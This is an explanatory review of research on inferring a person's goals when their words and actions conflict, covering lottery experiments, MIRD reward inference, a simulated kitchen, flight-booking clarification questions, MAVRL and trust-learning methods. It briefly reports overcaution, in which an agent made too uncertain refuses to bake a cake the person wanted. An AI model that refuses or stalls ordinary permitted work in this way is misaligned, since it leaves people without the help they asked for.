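AI systems already choose between a person's words and actions when the two conflict, and different systems choose differently. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, 267 people chose between lotteries and wrote instructions describing their preferences. The researchers gave one AI agent a person's earlier choices and another the written instructions, and asked both to predict the person's choices in new lotteries. The two agents disagreed on 25% of the questions with Claude Opus 4.5 and on 28% with GPT-5.4. When an agent had both the choices and the instructions, Claude followed the instructions in 67% of these conflicts and GPT in 49%. The paper attributes the difference to how the two companies train their models. The goal an assistant serves may therefore depend on which company built it, without any test of whether the person's words and actions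 expressed different goals.

Judgements about goals are also harder to check than judgements about positions. The lottery study used people's own later choices as the correct answer. This is a sensible standard for predicting choices, but it can't show whether choices deserve priority over words, because it assumes that they do. The paper notes that a person's true preferences may be unclear when impatience or a wish to look good makes their words and actions differ. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also leave open which of Alice's preferences is the "true" one.

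Two goals in one person also affect each other, unlike a light and a loudspeaker. *Constructive Alignment* describes how someone might resolve an inner conflict by revising a short-term goal so that it supports a deeper commitment. An assistant that puts the salad ingredients within reach might help settle the conflict it was trying to measure. People can also choose their words for their effect on the listener. If Alice knows the assistant acts on what she says, she has a reason to tell it something different from what she would tell a friend.

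An experiment on goals could copy the perception studies more closely than any has so far. Participants would watch someone speak and act, then report the goal behind the words, the goal behind the actions and whether the two were the same. Researchers would vary how reliable that person's words and actions had been, to see whether participants use reliability to judge the number of goals. The experiment would test how people reason about others, but it wouldn't determine which goal deserves help.

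### Keeping one goal and improving the model

A richer model of speech and action can often explain a conflict without assuming a second goal. For example, the person may mistakenly think that coconut milk is low in fat. An assistant that infers this mistake can correct it, whereas one that infers a separate wish for curry will help them cook a meal they don't want.

*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) describes a model that can represent such mistakes. It simulates combinations of goals, beliefs and plans, and calculates how probable each combination is given a person's actions. It can therefore compare the probability that someone wants a light dinner but has a false belief with the probability that they want curry. The model is designed to interpret statements about what someone believes, so the paper doesn't test it on this kind of conflict.

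Words can also be informative when they are not literally accurate. Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched*, assume that the same hidden traits shape what people say they would do and what they do, though not necessarily in the same way. In their example, two job-seekers state how likely they are to accept various jobs. One answers 90% every time, and the other answers 90% for well-paid jobs and 10% for the rest. Both may be exaggerating, but their answers still show that the second cares more about pay.

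Méango and colleagues applied this to retirement in the United States. In a 2016 survey, people under 65 were asked how likely they were to be working in two years if their health were good or poor, and the 2018 survey recorded what had happened. Taken literally, their answers implied that poor health raises the chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. Actual decisions implied a smaller effect, and the combined method gave estimates close to those from decisions alone. The method thus avoided taking exaggerated answers at face value. But the answers changed the estimate little, so this application is weak evidence that they added much to the information from decisions.

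The lottery study more directly supports a single source. Its agents predicted 74% of people's later choices from their earlier choices and 71% from their written instructions. With descriptions that Claude wrote from the same earlier choices, they predicted 73%. Better descriptions nearly closed the gap, so a second preference isn't needed to explain it. The rate of disagreement doesn't point to a second preference either. If their errors were independent, two agents that were right 74% and 71% of the time on two-way choices would disagree about 40% of the time, which is more often than these did.

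A richer model can also change the conclusion about dinner. Suppose this person makes 30% of their requests for something light only because they feel they ought to eat lightly, whatever they are cooking. Including this in the one-goal explanation raises the Bayes factor from 0.11 to 0.38 and the probability of one goal from 0.31 to 0.60. If there is one goal, it is now most likely the curry (probability 0.72).

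This approach can be made to support either cue. If 30% of the actions were empty instead, perhaps because the person often tidies while talking, the Bayes factor would again be 0.38, but the most likely single goal would be the salad, also at 0.72. Krasheninnikov and colleagues accept that modelling human biases can reduce such conflicts, but think a perfect model is very hard to achieve. The reliability of a richer model of one goal therefore depends on the evidence for its details. For example, an assistant can estimate how many requests were empty if it has heard the same person ask for something light before thirty dinners and has seen what they cooked and ate.

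## Acting when learned goals still disagree

Observing thirty dinners takes a month, and an assistant has to act in the meantime. Krasheninnikov and colleagues were among the early researchers to address this problem, in 2021. Their example is again Alice, who asks for toast but usually eats cake.

### Two confident answers about Alice

They describe goals with reward functions. A reward function gives every state of the world a score, and an agent tries to collect the highest total. In their version, the score is a weighted sum:

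r(s) = θ₁ f₁(s) + θ₂ f₂(s) + …

Each f is a feature of the state s, such as the number of cakes on the table, and each θ is a weight for how much the person values that feature. Learning someone's goal then means estimating the weights.

A program that learns from Alice's words would give toast a high weight, while one that learns from her past meals would give cake a high weight. Both may be almost certain, even though at least one of them is wrong.

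A robot can easily misjudge which options a person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who notices only the pack of peanuts with flashy packaging and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger pack will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. In the most extreme cases, this mistake leads the robot to believe the opposite of what it should.

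Multiplying the two likelihoods doesn't help here. Every candidate reward fits either the words or the meals very badly, so the product is tiny for all of them, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues expect the rescaled result to be useless. If the errors are normally distributed, the result is an average whose certainty doesn't depend on how much the words and meals conflict, as with the thermostat. They therefore use a broader distribution of possible rewards instead.

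### What a good distribution should include

An agent with such a distribution has to collect reward now, learn more about what the person wants, and preserve its ability to serve wishes it discovers later. It can't finish learning before it acts. Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that nobody would be happy with a household robot that had to learn how they want their walls painted before it would bake a cake.

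They propose four criteria for the distribution:

- It should include every reward that takes each weight from one source or the other. Alice's words may be right about toast while her meals are right about cake.
- It should include the trade-offs that lie between those of the two sources.
- It should keep any behaviour that both sources support. If both rewards lead a robot to wash dishes with soap, it shouldn't have to ask about soap.
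- It should give roughly equal probability to the behaviour that each source favours.

No method they tested fully meets all four. Including many rewards that neither source proposed protects the agent if both sources are partly wrong, but it also makes the agent doubt what the sources agree on.

How much variety the distribution needs also depends on where the agent will work. Two rewards that produce the same behaviour in the kitchen where the agent learned are interchangeable there. They may produce different behaviour in a new kitchen with other options, so an agent that will work in one needs a distribution that contains the true reward.

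### Mixing behaviour instead of averaging rewards

Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD) builds on an idea from *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). People who write a reward for a robot usually watch what the robot does and adjust the reward until the behaviour looks right. The final reward is therefore good evidence about desirable behaviour in that environment, even if its exact numbers are wrong.

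MIRD generates each possible reward as follows.

1. Draw a number b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of episodes. In each one, the agent follows the reward from Alice's words with probability b, and otherwise the reward from her past meals.
3. Find a single reward that would explain the whole set, as if one person with one goal had produced it.

Repeating these steps gives a distribution of rewards. Suppose Alice has toast in seven of ten simulated meals. If the rationality parameter is 1, the reward that explains this scores toast about 0.85 higher than cake, since e^0.85 is about 7/3. If she has each food five times, the scores are equal. In their experiments, Krasheninnikov and colleagues drew b from a distribution that favours values near 0 and 1. About 41% of draws fall below 0.1 or above 0.9, so many of the rewards stay close to one source.

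The method guarantees that an agent following any reward in the distribution will do at least as well, on average, as it would by following the worse of the two original rewards. Step 3 finds a reward whose behaviour matches the average of the simulated episodes, so following it produces a mixture of the two original behaviours. The true value of a mixture lies between the values of its parts. If toast is really worth 10 to Alice and cake is worth 4, the agent will earn between 4 and 10 on average.

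This guarantee is limited because it gives no protection when both sources are badly wrong. It also applies to an agent that follows one reward from the distribution, whereas Krasheninnikov and colleagues intend the agent to maximise the average reward across the distribution.

The obvious alternative is to average the two rewards directly, but they show with a small example that this can lose something that both sources agree on. The next table has the same structure, with invented numbers. The peanut bar contains nuts, and the toast and the cake do not.

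| Lunch | Reward from words | Reward from meals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toast | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Cake | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Peanut bar | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Either reward alone would lead the agent to a lunch without nuts, but their average leads it to the peanut bar. MIRD mixes only toast and cake, so it avoids the nuts. This is safer if Alice has an allergy that neither reward reflects. But if she would be happy with the bar, MIRD misses a good compromise, much as it would miss the coconut soup in the dinner example.

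A variant called MIRD-IF simulates episodes from every reward function that can be formed by taking each weight from one source or the other. It covers more possible errors than MIRD but preserves less of what the sources agree on.

| Method | Covers errors in separate weights | Covers intermediate trade-offs | Keeps behaviour both sources support | Balances the sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the rewards | No | No | Only if their behaviour matches completely | No |
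| Multiplying normal likelihoods | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| MIRD | No | Not in general | Yes | Yes |
| MIRD-IF | Yes | Yes | Only if every combination of weights gives the same behaviour | Yes |

### Cooking without closing off options

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested these methods in a simulated kitchen. The agent can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or avocado toast, but it can't undo any of these steps.

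The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

expected reward − λ × expected loss of future reward

For each possible reward, the loss is how much less of it the agent could still collect after taking the action than after doing nothing. λ sets how heavily the agent penalizes this loss. Because the penalty applies to single actions rather than whole plans, the agent can start cooking and pause just before a step that would rule out an option. If Alice wants either cake or toast, the agent should make the dough and then stop.

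In one test, one source gave toast a weight of 1 and the other gave cake a weight between 0.01 and 0.7. Adding the rewards always produced toast, but the size of a learned reward can be arbitrary. An agent rewarded only for cake will bake one whether the weight is 0.01 or 1. MIRD and MIRD-IF compare behaviour, so the imbalance affected them much less, though they sometimes led the agent to do nothing because the inferred reward happened to penalise dough.

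Too much doubt also caused failures. In another test, both sources favoured cake, with weights of about 0.1 and 1. Multiplying normal likelihoods, each with an SD of 1, gave an average weight of 0.55 with an SD of 0.71. This implies a 22% chance that Alice dislikes cake, so the agent refused to bake one, although it did under every other method.

The trade-off between caution and usefulness is clearest in a test with pasta. One source gave cake a weight of 3, the other gave toast 3, and both gave pasta 1. If each source could be wrong about any single weight, Alice might not value cake or toast at all, and pasta might be her favourite. The agent should then save the flour, as it did with MIRD-IF. But if at least one source is right about what she would eat, saving the flour achieves nothing, and the agent should make dough, as it did with MIRD. The better method depends on which errors the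 designer expects.

These tests used one small kitchen, five random seeds per result and mostly hand-written rewards, so they are more useful for understanding the methods' behaviour than for predicting performance in a real home.

None of these methods helps much when both sources depend on the same false assumption. But sometimes a person does something that the robot's model of them treats as impossible. Freedman and colleagues recommend that the robot then fall back on a safe default policy, since the model must be wrong.

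### When to ask about a flight

In an example from Krasheninnikov and colleagues, an assistant has to book a flight for Alice, who says she wants the shortest one but has usually chosen cheap flights. Her words imply a reward of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour, which would make an hour worth $9 to her. Her past choices imply −9 per dollar and −1 per hour, which would make an hour worth about 11 cents. The prices are unrealistically low, but they keep the arithmetic simple.

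| Flight | Best if an hour is worth |
|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | Less than $0.25 |
| $2, 5 hours | $0.25 to $1.33 |
| $6, 2 hours | $1.33 to $3 |
| $9, 1 hour | More than $3 |

Alice's words point to the $9 flight, and her past choices point to the $1 flight. Adding the rewards makes an hour worth exactly $1, so the assistant would book the $2 flight without doubt. That flight might suit her, but the assistant has no good evidence that it would.

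MIRD doesn't solve this problem either. Its rewards fit mixtures of the $1 and $9 flights, so they make both middle flights unattractive. MIRD-IF also allows for the possibility that Alice weighs a dollar and an hour equally, which favours the $2 flight. Krasheninnikov and colleagues conclude that the assistant should consider all four flights possible and ask Alice before booking.

A good question would be whether she would pay $4 more to arrive three hours sooner. A yes would rule out the two cheaper flights, and a no would rule out the two faster ones. Asking her to choose between real options may also work better than asking her to describe what she wants. In the lottery experiment in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, an AI agent given as few as two well-chosen past choices predicted people's later choices as well as one given their written instructions.

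Asking Alice whether to trust her words or her choices is less promising. People in that experiment also decided which of the two agents should act for them. When ties were excluded, 56% picked the more accurate agent, which is not significantly better than guessing.

Whether the assistant should ask Alice a question depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose it has narrowed the choice to the $2 and $6 flights, which seem equally likely to be right. The wrong flight would reduce Alice's satisfaction by 10 points, and answering a question would reduce it by 1. If the ticket is nonrefundable, booking immediately would reduce her satisfaction by 5 points on average, so the assistant should ask. If she can change the booking for free and correcting the assistant also reduces her satisfaction by 1 point, the average loss from booking immediately is only 0.5 points, so the assistant should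 book the flight and let her correct it if necessary.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built this reasoning into a system called REVOIR. It uses a language model to simulate how a user might answer a question, then estimates how much the answer would improve its next action. It subtracts a penalty for the effort of reading and answering, and asks the question only if doing so still beats acting immediately. Reducing uncertainty isn't enough to justify a question, because the answer may be irrelevant to the task, such as the colour of the walls when the robot is baking.

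In simulated cooking tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of users' hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, when it had examples of other users. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. In a separate question-answering test, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let simulated users correct a wrong answer, and REVOIR needed fewer questions and corrections in total than the other methods. Language models given more reasoning effort tended to ask fewer questions even when asking would have helped.

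The results come from simulated users whose requests were ambiguous, not from people whose words and actions conflicted. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to human conversation. It models the choice between acting and asking using expected regret, which is how much a person stands to lose by acting without knowing more.

If Alice can't be reached, the assistant can sometimes delay the final choice by reserving a seat or choosing a refundable ticket. More generally, *Constructive Alignment* recommends that a system do more to protect someone's future options when it is less certain about their preferences or when those preferences conflict more. The system should also consider its influence on the person's beliefs and preferences, since a booking assistant that shows Alice only cheap flights could narrow what she considers even if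 it buys nothing.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different goal. It analyses a robot designed to maintain people's ability to achieve their goals. The robot would ask for confirmation because people make mistakes, and would delay irreversible actions, but it would eventually obey, so even a cautious assistant shouldn't keep asking forever. As people made more mistakes, the robot would at first ask more often and then less often, because people would increasingly fail to confirm commands that had been right.

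### MAVRL: multiplying four kinds of feedback

Later work has returned to multiplication, with more detailed models of how each kind of evidence arises. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained a separate reward model for each of six kinds of simulated feedback, then combined the models as an ensemble. Combining them is difficult because separately trained rewards can have different scales, like the weights for cake and toast in the kitchen example.

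Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, avoid this by learning one reward from four kinds of feedback at once: demonstrations of a task, comparisons of two attempts, ratings of an attempt, and stops when the agent performs badly. Each kind has its own likelihood, so the probability of a stop, for example, rises as the agent's mistakes accumulate. MAVRL multiplies the four likelihoods and uses a neural network to approximate the posterior, so nobody has to choose weights for the different kinds of feedback.

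Using all four kinds of feedback, MAVRL scored 93.5 to 100 across six simulated tasks, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is about the score of an agent trained on the true reward. On the spacecraft-landing task, it scored 93.5, while averaging separately trained rewards scored 59.9. More feedback was not always better, since demonstrations alone scored 115.7 on that task.

Baur and colleagues also tested MAVRL with false assumptions about the feedback. Comparisons and demonstrations were noisier than assumed, ratings had extra noise, or people were more or less ready to stop the agent than assumed. The table shows average scores over ten runs in a grid world with a cliff.

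| Feedback with a false assumption | Score using only that kind | Score using all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 47 | 90 |
| Demonstrations | 15 | 38 |
| Ratings | 30 | 100 |
| Stops | 29 | 100 |
| All four | | 43 |

Multiplying likelihoods can therefore still work under a false assumption if the other evidence is good enough to compensate. Demonstrations were the exception, and a false assumption about them did as much damage as false assumptions about all the evidence. This may be because overestimating the rationality parameter distorts the likelihood at every step of a demonstration.

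These results are only partly reassuring for Alice. Her past meals resemble demonstrations, the kind of evidence for which false assumptions did the most harm. Also, in every test, Baur and colleagues simulated all the feedback from one true reward. Sources could be noisy or misleading about that reward, but none reflected a different one.

### Learning to trust, ignore or reverse a source

Another approach is to learn how far to trust each source. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, developed a method for robots that learn from several people's comparisons. All the sources share one reward R, and source k has its own trust value α_k. The probability that it prefers option i to option j is

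P(k prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_k × (R_i − R_j)))

If the trust value α_k is positive, the source tends to prefer the better option. If α_k is zero, the source's comparisons are random and the method ignores them. If α_k is negative, the source consistently prefers the worse option, so the method learns from the reverse of its comparisons. Trust can therefore reverse a source's influence, whereas estimates of unknown reliability can only reduce it.

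The method learns the reward and the trust values together, which creates an ambiguity. Suppose toast is worth 1 point more than cake, with a trust of 1 in Alice's words and −1 in her choices. The formula gives a probability of 0.73 that her words favour toast and 0.73 that her choices favour cake. The probabilities are the same if cake is worth 1 point more, with a trust of −1 in her words and 1 in her choices. No amount of data of this kind can show whether Alice wants toast and chooses badly, or wants cake and says the opposite.

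Hosseini and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by following the majority. They start with equal trust in every source and a reward that treats all options as equally good, so the first update moves the reward towards what most sources prefer. Later updates increase trust in sources that agree with the updated reward. The researchers compared this starting point with one that had large random differences in reward, running 200 simulations for each mixture of sources.

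| Sources | Correct reward, random start | Correct reward, equal start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 18% | 100% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 36% | 100% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 62.5% | 0% |

The method also worked well in robot simulations when most of the experts were reliable. With four simulated experts, one of them reversed so that it always preferred the worse behaviour, a robot arm learned to sweep an object into a target with a success rate of about 85%. The best alternative method reached about half that rate, and a robot trained on the true reward reached 100%. Reversed experts could be more useful than random ones. In one comparison on a walking task with 500 pieces of feedback, replacing a random expert with a reversed one raised the score from 263 to 533.

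Alice's words and choices offer no such majority. When Hosseini and colleagues tested the method on ten sources, half reliable and half reversed, it did about as well as chance. A designer could create a majority by counting every meal as a separate source, but the meals might all reflect the same weakness for cake.

Negative trust is also risky if Alice means what she says. An assistant that had learned to reverse her words would treat a request for soup as evidence that she doesn't want it. Hosseini and colleagues warn that reversing a source makes sense only if everyone shares the same underlying objective. Otherwise, reversal could override a legitimate minority view. It could also override a person's better intentions, which their habits may outnumber.

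### Do these methods represent separate goals?

MAVRL and signed trust each assume a single reward, so neither can represent two goals. MIRD comes closer because it starts with two rewards that may belong to different tasks, but it then explains every mixture of behaviour with a single reward. If Alice wants toast on weekdays and cake on Sundays, MIRD can produce a reward under which she has toast about five or six times a week, without learning that the day matters.

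Some related methods keep more than one set of preferences. Krasheninnikov and colleagues mention methods that learn a separate reward for each person or task. Hosseini and colleagues describe PrefMoE, a 2026 system that learns several rewards and blends them according to the behaviour it evaluates, but doesn't assign one to words and another to actions. Economists come closer to that separation. Some of the models that Méango and colleagues review in *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) give stated and actual choices separate parameters but limit how much those parameters can differ.

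An assistant can sometimes act well without settling whether Alice has one goal or two. Making dough and then pausing keeps both toast and cake possible, whether they are two guesses about one wish or two real wishes. The difference matters more when the assistant asks her a question. "Which do you really want?" makes sense if one guess is wrong, but it forces a false choice on her if she wants toast today and cake on Sunday. Asking what she would like for this meal avoids that problem, and her answer is all the assistant needs before it uses the dough.
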